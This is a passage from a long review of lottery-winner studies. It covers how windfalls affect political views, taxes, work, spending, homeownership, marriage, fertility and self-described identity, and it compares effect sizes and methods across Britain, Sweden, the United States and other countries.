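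This is weaker evidence than the party result because the analysis also compares different people, so lasting differences between heavy and light gamblers could produce the same pattern. When the researchers allowed the effect to differ by party, it was about 0.05 per unit of the logarithm among Conservative supporters and 0.001 among everyone else. Winning may have made some Conservatives more comfortable with the existing distribution of wealth, but there is no sign that it changed anyone else's view. The results therefore give little support for the word "inegalitarian" in the paper's title.

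*Can Money Change Who We Are?* (2011), another study based on surveys of lottery winners, found a change that sounds like the opposite. After a correction for the possibility that prize sizes were not random, unearned income appeared to strengthen traits linked to cooperation, empathy and enjoying company, and to weaken the tendency towards negative emotions. The study examined the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Economists already knew that children's character skills predict their later wages, and this study looked for an effect of money on personality.

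Personality traits describe how someone usually feels and behaves, not what they think is right. A woman who has paid off her debts may worry less and see her friends more often without wanting anything different from life. Empathy is harder to separate from values, because someone who became lastingly more concerned about other people would probably rank their values differently. The result also depends on how well the correction worked, since personality may affect how much people gamble and therefore how much they win. The Swedish survey found no measurable change in trust in other people, which one might expect to rise with agreeableness.

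If both findings are right, winners became warmer towards other people while moving towards a party that favours lower taxes. This is quite possible, since many people are generous to their neighbours and also resent paying tax.

### Winners in the United States

In the United States, Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) studied people who had won much larger prizes. For *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution*, they interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern state between 1983 and 2000. According to Brännlund and colleagues, the prizes ranged from $48,000 to $15.1 million, with an average of about $1.8 million, and the lottery paid them in yearly instalments over 20 years. Among winners who had bought their tickets alone rather than with a group, 83 per cent won more than $1 million.

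Doherty and colleagues compared people who had won larger and smaller lottery prizes. The bigger winners were more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to government redistribution, but their broader views on economic inequality and on the government's role in social insurance hardly differed. The survey also asked four general questions about social stratification. Bet On It's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?* quotes the researchers as reporting that only one of the four estimates came close to statistical significance and that three had the opposite sign from the one they expected.

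If money changes people's outlook, these winners had enough of it for the change to show. But with only 342 people, the survey could have missed a moderate shift, so its null results are less informative than the Swedish ones. The comparison among people who shared tickets is also less reliable, because the amount each person received depended partly on how many others were in the group.

For *The Rich Are Different* (2016), Erik Peterson looked up lottery winners in voter files, the official lists of registered voters, instead of interviewing them. The sample covered 1,933 prizes of between $10,000 and $1.7 million, won from 2000 to 2012. People who had won more were slightly more likely to be registered as Republicans in 2013.

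Brännlund and colleagues write that Peterson found the effect only among people not previously registered with a party, while HuffPost describes a modest effect among those already registered and a much larger one among the rest. Both descriptions fit the view that party loyalty forms early and that later events mainly sway people who don't yet have it. They also fit the explanation that few people update their registration when their views change, since a registered Democrat could move to the right for years without changing theirs.

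If winning also made some people register, newly registered people who won more might not be comparable with those who won less. This is probably a minor problem, because winning had little effect on turnout in Geys and Sørensen's Norwegian data.

### Why the British estimate is so large

In their 2023 draft, Brännlund and colleagues put the earlier lottery studies on roughly the same scale as their own. The table shows the effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations (SD) or percentage points. The estate tax figures are approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct them from averages for broad prize bands.

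| Country and outcome | Effect of $100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: strength of support for the Conservatives over Labour | 1.50 SD | 0.53 |
| Sweden: left-right placement | 0.022 SD | 0.015 |
| Sweden: support for a conventional right-wing party | 1.5 points | 0.8 |
| US: registered Republican, prize in dollars | 0.35 points | 0.35 |
| US: registered Republican, prize as a logarithm | 1.3 points | 0.7 |
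| US: wants to abolish the estate tax, prize won alone | 0.3 points | 0.1 |
| US: wants to abolish the estate tax, shared prize | 2.3 points | 1.4 |
| Sweden: does not support bringing back the inheritance tax | 0.2 to 2.3 points | varies with the cut-off |

The Swedish and American results are broadly similar, but the British effect on left-right placement is nearly 70 times the Swedish one. Taken literally, the British estimate implies that $100,000 would move someone about 2.2 points on the seven-point scale, enough to turn a weak Labour supporter into a weak Conservative supporter.

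Brännlund and colleagues started from another of the British estimates, in which a win of £500 or more shifted support by 0.124 points, or 0.085 SD. They calculated that these wins averaged about £2,745, compared with £62 for smaller wins, so the shift of 0.085 SD corresponds to an extra £2,683. Scaling this up gives 3.17 SD per £100,000, or 1.50 SD per $100,000 at 2011 prices.

The British analysis included few large wins. Its wins total about £2 million, whereas respondents to the Swedish survey had won $277 million. If the Swedish estimate for left-right placement held in Britain, a typical win of £500 or more would shift someone's placement by about 0.001 SD. The British standard error was 0.030 SD, so the estimate had to reach about 0.059 SD to be statistically significant. With data this imprecise, a small true effect can reach significance only if chance or bias greatly exaggerates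 it.

Much of the discrepancy between the British and Swedish results comes from scaling up the effect of a small win to estimate that of a large one. If opinions respond to proportional increases in the prize, as a logarithmic scale implies, the results barely conflict. The British estimate then predicts a shift of 0.034 SD when a prize rises 11-fold from $10,000 to $110,000, close to the Swedish estimate of 0.022 SD for an extra $100,000.

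However, the logarithm also implies that going from £1 to £10 changes people's politics as much as going from £10,000 to £100,000. That is hard to believe, and Powdthavee and Oswald themselves argue that tiny wins should have no effect. They also entered the prize in pounds, in a model that also compares different people. Each £1,000 then raised the chance of supporting the Conservatives over Labour by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the effect was no longer significant. Brännlund and colleagues object to Peterson's logarithms for the same reason. They calculate that the logarithms make the last dollar of a $10,000 prize matter 170 times as much as the last dollar of a $1.7 million prize.

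**Unknown ticket purchases.** Comparing people with themselves over time removes lasting differences between heavy and light gamblers, but not changes in how much someone gambles. A new job might lead a man to buy more tickets that year and also to become more Conservative, without any prize affecting his politics. The survey question makes this worse by asking for a yearly total. Someone who reports £500 may have won £10 fifty times, so the total may reflect how often they played more than how lucky they were.

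Powdthavee and Oswald found that supporting the Conservatives did not predict the size of a person's win in the following year. That is evidence against politics driving gambling, but something else could still have changed both in the same year. The same check found that people's winnings fell after they completed a degree, which would not happen if the amounts depended on luck alone. Powdthavee and Oswald also looked at people who had won exactly £1 and found no sign that they were more Conservative, but the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, so this check could have missed a sizeable difference.

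British respondents reported their winnings from memory, while the Swedish researchers took prizes from lottery records. Random memory errors usually pull an estimate towards zero, so they would make the British effect look too small. Misreporting could exaggerate the effect only if it were systematic, for instance if people who were becoming more Conservative also became more willing to mention their winnings.

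British winners answered within about a year of winning, while many Swedish winners had already spent much of the money when they answered. Adjusting for this difference raises the Swedish estimate for left-right placement to 0.056 SD (standard error 0.033), but the British estimate is still about 27 times as large. The British data also don't clearly show that the effect fades. Wins from the previous two years had less than half the effect of current wins on the strength of party support, but nearly the same effect on the choice between the two parties.

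Labour governed Britain for most of this period, so some of the movement could be ordinary discontent with the government. People who lost their jobs also seemed to move to the right, which Powdthavee and Oswald think may have been a protest. Discontent might help explain the direction of the shift, but hardly its size. The United States and Sweden have very different tax systems and welfare states, yet their results are similar. For differences between countries to explain the size of the British shift, Britons would have to be dozens of times more sensitive to money than Americans or Swedes.

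The small amount of money and the logarithm probably explain most of the difference, though changes in gambling habits may also have introduced bias. The British study is therefore some evidence that winners lean to the right, but not a reliable measure of how far.

### Do winners vote for their own interests?

Powdthavee and Oswald contrast two accounts of why people hold their political views. People may be moved by ethical convictions, or they may vote for their own benefit, with their choices then becoming "embroidered in the mind with a form of moral rhetoric". Powdthavee and Oswald think their results favour self-interest. In a shorter article, they add that even a modest win has a fairly large effect. If they are right, people's stated principles could change whenever their finances change.

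Their theoretical model describes a voter choosing how left-wing a government to support. A more left-wing government provides more public services, P, and pays for them with a higher income tax rate, t. The voter wants to maximise:

g × v(P) + (1 − g) × u(y(1 − t))

Here y is the voter's income, v and u are the satisfaction they get from public services and private spending respectively, and g is the weight they give to public services. Each percentage point of tax costs a richer voter more pounds, but each pound matters less to them. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Richer voters want a less left-wing government if this measure is below one and a more left-wing government if it is above one. According to a footnote in the paper, the observed shift to the right implies a value above one, but this contradicts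 the paper's proof.

A lottery win fits the model even less well, because Britain does not tax lottery prizes. An extra percentage point of tax on all income takes about £200 a year from someone who earns £20,000, whether or not they have won. A winner will mind the loss less with money in the bank, so in this model a self-interested winner should move slightly to the left. Only a tax that applied to the prize money, such as a wealth or inheritance tax, would push them to the right, and the model does not include one.

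The sums are also too small to give most winners much financial reason to change party. Converted to yearly income in the same way as the Swedish prizes, £2,745 is worth about £165 a year. A large rise in household income should matter far more, but it had no visible effect on party support in the same analysis. The estimate for a doubling of income was slightly negative, and its 95 per cent interval rules out a shift to the right of more than about 0.02 points, compared with 0.135 for a win of £500 or more. Errors in the income data could hide some of the effect, but the contrast counts against the idea that voters are acting on financial self-interest.

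Even if money does change people's politics, their motives need not be selfish. A reply on Good Authority, a website about political science, argues that people may vote for what they think is good for the public, but that their finances affect their view of what that is. For example, people who never fly are unlikely to see inconvenient airports as a serious public problem, but they may change their minds once they start buying plane tickets. In that case, lottery winners would care about the public good as much as before but change their minds about what serves it.

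### Taxes on the winner's own wealth

The evidence for self-interest is much stronger when the question is about a tax that winners might pay. In both the American and the Swedish survey, bigger winners were more hostile to taxes on wealth or inheritance, while their broader views about inequality changed little or not at all. Doherty and colleagues conclude that self-interest affects opinions on policies whose consequences people can easily see, but has limited influence on their general political outlook.

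The results of the two surveys agree despite large differences. The American winners had typically received far more money, and the Swedes were judging taxes that their country had already abolished. The effect may also weaken as prizes grow. In the American survey, each extra $100,000 seems to have mattered more among people with smaller, shared prizes than among those who had won alone, although the estimate for shared prizes is very uncertain.

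The British analysis did not cover opinions about particular taxes, and Peterson's voter files could not show them, but both studies found some movement towards the party of the right. Opposition to taxes on wealth could explain a small shift of this kind, because winners who don't want their prize taxed have a reason to prefer the party less likely to tax it.

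## What official records show winners doing: work, spending and family

Winners' opinions change little, except about taxes on their own wealth, but their working lives change much more. Tax and population registers track these changes across whole countries, without the missing replies and faulty memories that affect surveys. The registers record earnings, homes, marriages and births, but not the reasons for people's choices.

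### How much less winners work

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses American tax records from 1999 to 2016. State lotteries report larger prizes to the tax authorities, and the researchers linked these reports to winners' wages and tax returns. Their main sample has 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000. The median gain was about $44,000 and only about one in ten exceeded $200,000, after tax and with married winners' prizes split between the spouses.

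The records don't show which draw people entered or how many tickets they bought, so the researchers could not compare players within a draw, as the Swedish studies do. Instead, they used an event study, which lines up people's earnings by the number of years before or after a win, and compared winners with people who would win in a later year. Suppose one woman wins in 2005 and another in 2011. Between 2003 and 2007, the first woman's pay falls from $30,000 to $27,000 while the second's rises from $30,000 to $31,000. The estimated effect of winning is a $4,000 fall in pay. This assumes the two women's pay would have changed by similar amounts if neither had won. In the real data, the two groups' earnings moved in parallel for years before the first group's win.

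Winners' wages fell by about 10 per cent in the first year and stayed down. For each extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year over the next five years. The fall was $1.30 for households in the bottom quarter of incomes and $3.10 for those in the top quarter. Poorer winners were more likely to stop working, however. An extra $100,000 of wealth lowered the chance of having a job by about 5 percentage points in the bottom quarter and 2 in the top.

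Like Brännlund and colleagues in Sweden, Golosov and colleagues converted prizes to yearly income, but they spread each prize over the winner's remaining years up to the age of 80, at 2.5 per cent interest. This let them estimate the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. For each extra dollar, households earned about 52 cents less, paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 58 cents more. Those in the bottom quarter used more of the money to buy things, spending 73 cents more and earning 31 cents less, while those in the top quarter used more of it to work less, spending 50 cents more and earning 67 cents less.

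Swedish winners cut back less on work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared players with the same chances of winning, as the attitude survey did. A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) lowered a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 hours less a week, which accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in wages. They were no more likely to change employer, occupation or industry.

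Cesarini and colleagues used a model of a whole working life to estimate how much of a prize winners eventually give up in after-tax earnings. Someone who wins $100,000 at age 20 would forgo about $17,000 (a lifetime propensity of −0.17), and someone who wins it at 60 about $4,000 (−0.04). The model assumes that everyone stops work by 65, so a 60-year-old has only five years of earnings left to give up. The difference therefore need not mean that young people care more about leisure.

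*Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, 2015) studied people who subscribed to the Dutch State Lottery between 2005 and 2008. A prize of €100,000 lowered yearly earnings by about €1,160 after one year and €1,770 after three, but had no clear effect on whether people had a job. Dutch employees can usually change their hours without changing jobs, so a winner who wants more free time has little need to resign. Earnings fell mainly among young single people without children. However, the sample had fewer than a hundred prizes above €100,000, and most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

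### Why the American estimates are larger

The headline drops in earnings, 52 cents per dollar in the United States and 14 cents in Sweden, are not directly comparable because the American figure covers both spouses' earnings before tax, while the Swedish one covers only the winner's earnings after tax. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both countries' results using the same definitions. The Swedish figures are for someone who wins at age 30.

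| Fall in earnings per extra dollar of unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax, 2.5% interest | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's earnings before tax, 2.5% interest | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Winner's earnings before tax, 1.5% interest | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's earnings after tax, 1.5% interest | 41 cents | 14 cents |

The interest rate matters because a prize yields less income per year at a lower rate, so the same fall in earnings is larger per dollar of that income. Tax matters more. Sweden takes a large share of each extra krona earned, so Swedes who work less lose much less spending money than the fall in their gross pay suggests. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) found a fall of only 11 cents per dollar among winners in Massachusetts because they counted prizes before tax and assumed 10 per cent interest. Golosov and colleagues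 get 13 cents from their own data when they make the same choices.

Using the same definitions removes about half the difference between the American and Swedish headline figures. The remaining gap is still large: per $100 won, the reduction in yearly earnings is about 40 per cent smaller for Swedish and Dutch households than for American ones, although the Dutch estimate is imprecise.

The American method could explain part of the difference between the countries. It relies on when people win rather than how much, so if winning changes people's lives in ways unrelated to the money, the estimate will wrongly attribute those changes to the money. Some evidence suggests that this error is not serious. Bulman, Fairlie and colleagues (2021) compared American parents who had won larger and smaller prizes, and found that earnings fell by $1.17 a year per $100 won before tax, close to the $1.29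 that Golosov and colleagues found on the same measure. The difference between the countries is therefore probably real, though nobody has established its cause. This difference is a reason not to treat any one country's figure as a measure of how much people value work.

### Working less without valuing work less

Economists call the change in behaviour that follows from having more money an income effect, provided that preferences and wages stay the same. A simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose a woman chooses her weekly hours to maximise:

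a × ln(consumption) + (1 − a) × ln(leisure)

The logarithms mean that each extra dollar or free hour adds less satisfaction than the one before. The number a is the weight she gives to consumption. She consumes her wages plus any unearned income, and her leisure is whatever remains of her available time after work. At her best choice, the pay from a little more work adds exactly as much satisfaction as the lost leisure takes away:

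a × wage ÷ consumption = (1 − a) ÷ leisure

Writing consumption and leisure in terms of her hours and rearranging gives:

earnings = a × wage × available time − (1 − a) × unearned income

Suppose a is 0.4, she has 100 hours available a week and her wage is $25 an hour. Without a windfall, she works 40 hours and earns 0.4 × $25 × 100 = $1,000 a week. She then wins a prize that pays $500 a week. Her earnings fall to $1,000 − 0.6 × $500 = $700, for which she works 28 hours. Each week she earns $300 less, has 12 more free hours and has $200 more to spend.

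Her preferences have not changed. If she had sold all her available time before the win, she would have had $2,500 a week. She kept 60 hours for herself, worth $1,500, or 60 per cent of that total. After the win the total is $3,000 and she keeps 72 hours, worth $1,800, again 60 per cent.

A change in values could produce the same working hours. If she had won nothing but had come to care more about free time, so that a fell to 0.28, she would also work 28 hours, and her tax record would show the same pay. If her wealth and values both changed, her pay would show only their combined effect.

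The model assumes that the parameter a stays fixed, so it cannot test whether a win changes it. A researcher could calculate a from a winner's hours before and after the win, but a difference could mean either that her tastes had changed or that the formula had never described them well. The model also treats work only as lost leisure, so it leaves out people who like their job or think they ought to have one, including winners who give those reasons for staying in work.

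Real winners cut their working hours less than the woman in the example. If she responded like the average American household, she would still work about 30 hours, and at the Swedish rate about 33. To fit such a modest response, Cesarini and colleagues treat only 1,880 hours a year, a full-time Swedish job, as available for work, and estimate the weight on consumption at 0.87. That weight depends heavily on how many hours the model counts as available, so it doesn't mean that Swedes value consumption twice as much as she does.

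With that adjustment, a model in which nobody's preferences change matches the fall in Swedish winners' earnings fairly closely for ten years. A change of values is therefore not needed to explain why winners work less, though it could still have contributed.

Winners' choice of jobs fits the same explanation. American winners who stayed in employment changed jobs about as often as before, but they moved to different kinds of employer. Golosov and colleagues found that an extra $10,000 of unearned income a year made winners about 2 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying employer, and about 2 points less likely to have moved to a higher-paying one. The researchers suggest that these winners gave up pay for better conditions, such as flexible hours or less tiring work. Some employees also started small businesses that earned no more than $15,000 a year, but more profitable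 businesses did not become more common. These winners may have wanted to be their own boss more than to get richer. People who disliked their commute or their manager before the win would make the same choices once they could afford to.

### Do winners squander the money?

Press stories often describe winners who lose everything. Fortune (2016) reported that "nearly a third of lottery winners declare bankruptcy", citing an American board for financial planners. A bankruptcy rate alone does not establish that the money caused the bankruptcies, because some people buy tickets when they are already in debt. If the figure were accurate and the money were the cause, it would support Durkheim's view that sudden wealth removes the limits on what people want.

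The best test of the popular story that lottery winners go broke comes from Florida. *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2011) compared people who won $50,000 to $150,000 in the state's Fantasy 5 game with people who won small prizes. The larger prizes postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Vanderbilt University (2009) had earlier announced that almost 2,000 Fantasy 5 winners were linked to a bankruptcy within five years of winning, but that count includes small winners, so it does not show that large prizes lead to bankruptcy.

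In the study, large winners ended up bankrupt about as often as small winners. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rescue people from debt with a single payment, but it doesn't show that prizes ruin people. The study also doesn't cover multimillion-dollar jackpots, which feature in most stories of ruined winners.

An early draft of *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2008) lists several reasons why money might fail to prevent bankruptcy. Recipients might be impatient, treat a windfall differently from other money, or get used to a more expensive way of life. Only the last resembles Durkheim's fear. A winner who impatiently spends the prize in a year may have been just as impatient before winning.

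Swedish winners spend their prizes slowly. The attitude survey found that their registered wealth declined over roughly two decades. The labour study compared people who won a lump sum in the Triss lottery with people who won monthly payments, and both groups reduced their earnings by similar amounts for similar periods. If the lump-sum winners had quickly wasted their prizes, they would have had to return to their previous earnings, while the monthly winners would not.

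On average, American winners also save most of their prizes. Golosov and colleagues estimated winners' wealth from their investment income, then used it to estimate how much of the prize they used each year. Winners used about $8,300 a year, compared with $7,500 if they had spread the money evenly over their lives. Their spending did not escalate either. It rose by about $4,900 in the first year, and the average increase over the whole period after the win was about $4,400. People whose wants grew with every purchase should show larger increases in later years, at least until the money ran out.

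The average combines very different results for richer and poorer winners. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2022) studied Americans who won between the ages of 25 and 44. Five years later, higher earners had kept their gains in wealth, but lower earners' gains had almost vanished. Much of the initial difference arose because higher earners were more likely to put the money into a house. The researchers estimated wealth from investment income and local house prices, which don't capture credit card repayments or car purchases, so a low-paid winner who paid off a card and replaced a broken car would appear to have kept nothing.

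Singaporean lottery winners aged 50 to 70 spent about half of their winnings within a year, according to survey research by Seonghoon Kim of Singapore Management University (SMU) and Kanghyock Koh of Korea University, reported in SMU's *Winning big, spending fast* (2025). Most of the extra spending went on everyday goods rather than cars or jewellery. Households with little access to cash or credit spent more than twice as large a share as the others. About half of those who played won something in a 12-month period, so the typical prize must have been small, and spending half of it on everyday goods is hardly reckless.

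The popular claim is wrong about typical winners. Some winners use up their money quickly, especially those who had little to begin with, but they often had bills to pay and things to replace.

### Homes, marriages and children

Bulman and colleagues studied younger winners using records of more than 888,000 people who had won at least $1,000. They compared how the lives of people who won larger and smaller amounts changed. They then subtracted the difference in changes between people of the same age who would later win larger and smaller amounts, in case the two groups' lives were already changing differently before they won.

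Among winners who did not own a home before the win, each $100,000 won raised the share who owned one by 5.4 percentage points after a year and 4.2 points after five years. Prizes above $1 million raised it by 37 points. Prizes of $50,000 to $100,000, which rarely cover the price of a house, still raised it by nearly 7 points, and almost all of these buyers took out a mortgage. This suggests they had wanted to buy a home but lacked the deposit.

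Higher earners were more than twice as likely as lower earners to respond to a given sum by buying a home. The gap largely disappeared among winners of more than $1 million, who can usually pay cash, so access to mortgages may explain part of it. Lower earners with a moderate prize may still fail a bank's checks on their income or credit history. Different priorities may also play a part, because lower earners bought fewer homes even with prizes of $500,000 to $1 million, which should have been enough to buy one outright.

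Money also led some people to marry. Each $100,000 won raised the share of single winners who were married a year later by 2.7 percentage points, about the same as the share who marry in a normal year. The effect had roughly halved after five years, partly because some couples divorced and partly because other people married later. It was similar for men and women, larger for those with low earnings or no savings, and no larger for prizes of millions than for prizes of around $300,000. This fits the idea that some couples wait to marry until they feel financially secure, and that beyond a certain point more money makes no difference.

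Lottery wins in the United States mostly changed the timing of births. An extra $100,000 raised the chance of having a child in the following year by 0.4 percentage points, mainly among people who had no children. After five years, the total number of births was almost the same as it would have been without the money, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than one child per 100 winners. Only prizes above $1 million seemed to increase family size, and that result was of borderline statistical significance. The nearly unchanged total suggests that some winners had the children they were already planning a little sooner, rather than developing a new desire for children.

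In Taiwan, lottery winners had more children. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,218 households that had won more than NT$1 million (about $33,000) with households that had won less than NT$10,000. Six years after the win, the large winners had 6.6 more children per 100 households than they would otherwise have had. Small winners had 32 children per 100 households in the same period, so the increase was about a fifth. Nearly all of it came from previously childless households. The effect was stronger among those with low incomes or no savings. Large prizes also made single people more likely to marry.

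The American and Taiwanese results are closer than they look. The average large prize in Taiwan was about NT$19 million, or roughly $630,000, so the increase there was about one child per 100 households for each $100,000 won. That is about the largest effect the American estimates allow. Most of the Taiwanese effect came from prizes above NT$10 million, which is close to the estimated cost of raising a child to adulthood. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people would like to have children once they have saved enough. The results fit that reading, but the records do not show whether the winners had wanted a child before they could afford one.

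The evidence on weddings and house purchases has the same gap, so the case that winners mostly pursue aims they already had is indirect. The largest changes tend to occur among people who had been short of money, and winners choose things that many people without a prize also want. Their tastes in places to live don't change dramatically either. Golosov and colleagues found that the share of American winners who moved house rose by about a quarter in the first year, but most of the extra moves were within the same county, and winners did not generally choose neighbourhoods with less poverty or more graduates.

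Some winners may use the money to pursue old aims that are less welcome to other people, such as leaving a marriage. Golosov and colleagues found that winning made married people less likely to divorce, but Bulman and colleagues dispute this. They found the same apparent effect among people who had won as little as $600, which is too little to prevent many divorces, and it disappeared when they compared larger prizes with smaller ones. They found instead that bigger prizes slightly increased divorce, mainly among women with low earnings and only in states where the law does not require an equal split of the winnings. A woman who leaves her husband after a win has changed her life dramatically, but she may have wanted to leave for years and been unable to afford it.

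## What winners say about themselves: identity, work and wellbeing

Since the 1970s, sociologists and psychologists have asked lottery winners questions that can't be answered from tax records, such as whether a winner who went down to three days a week had stopped caring about her job or had never cared much for it. Winners know their own motives but also have reasons to describe themselves in a good light.

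### Who gives up work

In 1987 the American sociologist Roy Kaplan published a survey of 576 lottery winners from 12 states, with prizes from $50,000 to several million dollars. Most had kept working. About one in four of the 139 who had won at least $1 million had stopped, while nobody with the smallest prizes had. The lotteries paid the million-dollar winners in yearly instalments, so they had at most $35,000 a year to spend, according to Larsson.

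People with interesting, well-paid jobs tended to stay in them however much they had won, while people in badly paid, unskilled jobs were far more likely to leave. The two groups may still value work equally. A warehouse packer may care as much as a lawyer about being useful, but have a job that offers little besides the wage.

These figures are shaky. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004), in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, report that only 24 per cent of the people Kaplan surveyed replied. They also cite a study he published nine years earlier, in which nearly 80 per cent of million-dollar winners had quit their jobs. Americans' attitudes to work can hardly have changed that much in nine years, so the difference probably has more to do with who was in each sample.

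Arvey and colleagues studied whether winners' attachment to work predicted whether they kept working. They wrote to 1,337 winners in Ohio and Iowa, and 185 replied, or 16 per cent of those who received the letter. The sample fell to 117 after they excluded people who had already retired or had left questions blank. Prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million and averaged $3.63 million. Only 17 winners (14.5 per cent) had stopped working. About 63 per cent still worked full-time for the same employer, 11 per cent worked there part-time and 10 per cent had started a business. Those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for those who stopped.

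The researchers measured work centrality, meaning how important work is in a person's life. Winners rated its importance from 1 to 7 and said how far they agreed with six statements, such as "Work should be considered central to life". In simplified form, the result was:

log odds of stopping = 0.31 × p − 0.47 × c − 0.06 × p × c + other characteristics

Here p is the prize minus the average prize, in millions of dollars, and c is the person's work centrality score minus the average score. The odds are the chance of stopping work divided by the chance of carrying on. Each extra point of work centrality multiplies the odds of stopping by about 0.63 for someone with an average prize, about 0.43 for a $10 million winner, and about 0.78 for someone who won $23,000. People who win small prizes have to keep working whatever they think of it, so their attitudes have less effect on what they do.

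This fits the idea that a prize lets people act on values they already had. One respondent, a 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million, called the money "just a bonus that came my way" and did not expect it to change his goals or work habits.

But the statistical evidence is weak. The model uses about a dozen variables to explain why 17 people stopped working, so a handful of different answers could have changed the result. When Arvey and colleagues looked at work centrality on its own, it had no significant correlation with stopping work.

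### Swedish winners and their families

The survey that Larsson analysed went out in 2005 to Swedes who had won more than 500,000 kronor (about $67,000) in the Triss or Kombi lottery. The largest prize was 7.5 million kronor (about $1 million). More than half replied, a far higher rate than in the American surveys. In *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, Furåker and Hedenus (2009) used the answers to study whether winners cut back on work. Fewer than 12 per cent had quit, about 24 per cent had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16 per cent had shortened their hours. Some had done more than one of these, and 62 per cent had done none.

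The money had less effect than even these modest figures suggest. Sellerberg (2011), reviewing Anna Hedenus's doctoral thesis on the same winners, notes that almost everyone who took leave was away for less than a month. The people who quit were around 60 and said they had other reasons for leaving. Larsson reports that only half of those who had reduced their hours gave the win as the reason.

Berglund (2009), in *Viljan att förvärvsarbeta efter en lotterivinst* ("The will to work after a lottery win"), examined the 227 respondents who had a job when they won and had not reached retirement. About 21 per cent worked less than before. Every extra 100,000 kronor in winnings raised the odds of cutting back by 4 per cent. People who fully agreed that having a job was very important to them had less than a third of everyone else's odds of cutting back. An encouraging atmosphere at work lowered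 the odds by nearly as much.

The expectations of family and friends mattered more than either. Winners whose relatives or friends expected them to take more time off had almost four times the odds of cutting back on work. For an otherwise typical winner, such expectations raised the predicted chance from 29 to 62 per cent. Raising the prize from 123,000 kronor to 1 million added only about 6 percentage points.

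A man who drops a day's work because his wife wants to see more of him has changed his behaviour but not necessarily his opinion of work. His attitude to work may also affect what his family expects, since relatives are more likely to expect time off from someone who has talked about it for years.

Accounts of this survey differ on which winners cut back on work. Larsson writes that many did so to be at home with young children, but Berglund found that winners with children at home were much less likely to cut back. Sellerberg describes the group as middle-aged women without children at home. Fewer than 50 of Berglund's 227 winners had cut back at all, so any description of them is uncertain.

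Belgium's Win for Life lottery is a purer test because it pays winners an income until they die. Larsson summarises a survey in which only a few of 84 such winners had stopped working or reduced their hours. The biggest change was that they worried less about the future.

### The trouble with asking afterwards

Berglund and the American researchers both asked winners how much work mattered to them after they had won, in some cases more than ten years after. By then, winners' answers could be a result of what they had done since. A clerk who quit three years ago might be asked whether work should be central to life. She has a motive to say no, because saying yes would mean admitting that her own life lacks something central. A colleague who won just as much but kept working has a motive to say yes. Even if the two women had valued work equally before they won, their answers would now seem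 to explain their choices. Östling's theory of self-serving morals, described earlier, predicts this kind of adjustment.

Arvey and colleagues acknowledged the problem and offered an indirect check. If money makes people care less about work, those who won more should score lower on work centrality. They found no significant relationship, but in a sample of 117 a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to count as significant. In Berglund's larger sample, the size of the prize had a slight negative correlation (−0.10) with fully agreeing that a job is very important. This was not significant either, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.23 to 0.03. Both surveys are therefore compatible with a modest loss of attachment to work.

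About 66 per cent of the American winners rated the importance of work at 5 or more out of 7, compared with 81 per cent in a national survey of 1,000 people. This comparison is harder to interpret because the survey took place in 1982, nearly 20 years earlier, and lottery players may have differed from other Americans to begin with. Arvey and colleagues also cite Israeli research in which work centrality stayed fairly stable over 12 years. That suggests the questionnaire is reliable, but it doesn't show whether work centrality stays stable in people who have just become millionaires.

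### "They are who they are"

Winners describe themselves in similar ways. Of the Swedish winners who answered the question, 98 per cent said it was at least fairly true that they had cared about staying themselves, and three-quarters said they would want to work however much money they had. Only a third felt rich, and about 70 per cent agreed that after a while one realises it isn't really that much money.

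Larsson contrasts these answers with the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's idea that people in consumer societies are always trying to become someone else. A large prize should give them the means to do so, but hardly any of the Swedish winners used it that way. 17 per cent bought a new home, fewer moved to a new neighbourhood, and of 326 who had been living with a partner when they won, only four had since separated. Half of the winners did travel more.

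Larsson argues that winners "tame" the money to hold on to their identity, their everyday world and their relationships. As evidence, he compares people who won a lump sum with those who received monthly instalments. The lump-sum winners had nearly four times the odds of having put most of the money into savings, investments or paying off debts. Larsson thinks they handle the money more carefully because receiving it all at once is a bigger threat to their identity. A simpler explanation is that anyone who wants a lump sum to last 20 years has to save most of it, whereas the lottery has already spread out a monthly prize. Both groups could have had the same plans and felt equally sure of who they were.

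Hedenus also interviewed 14 of the winners. In Innovations Report's *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them*, she says that people commonly explain why they haven't changed more by saying "they are who they are". They kept working because they liked their jobs, needed company and routine, or thought of work as part of their identity. Some pointed out that two million kronor would not support them for long. Hedenus sees this as a choice, because the money would pay for a few extravagant years, but most winners preferred to keep it as security.

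### Do winners only seem unchanged?

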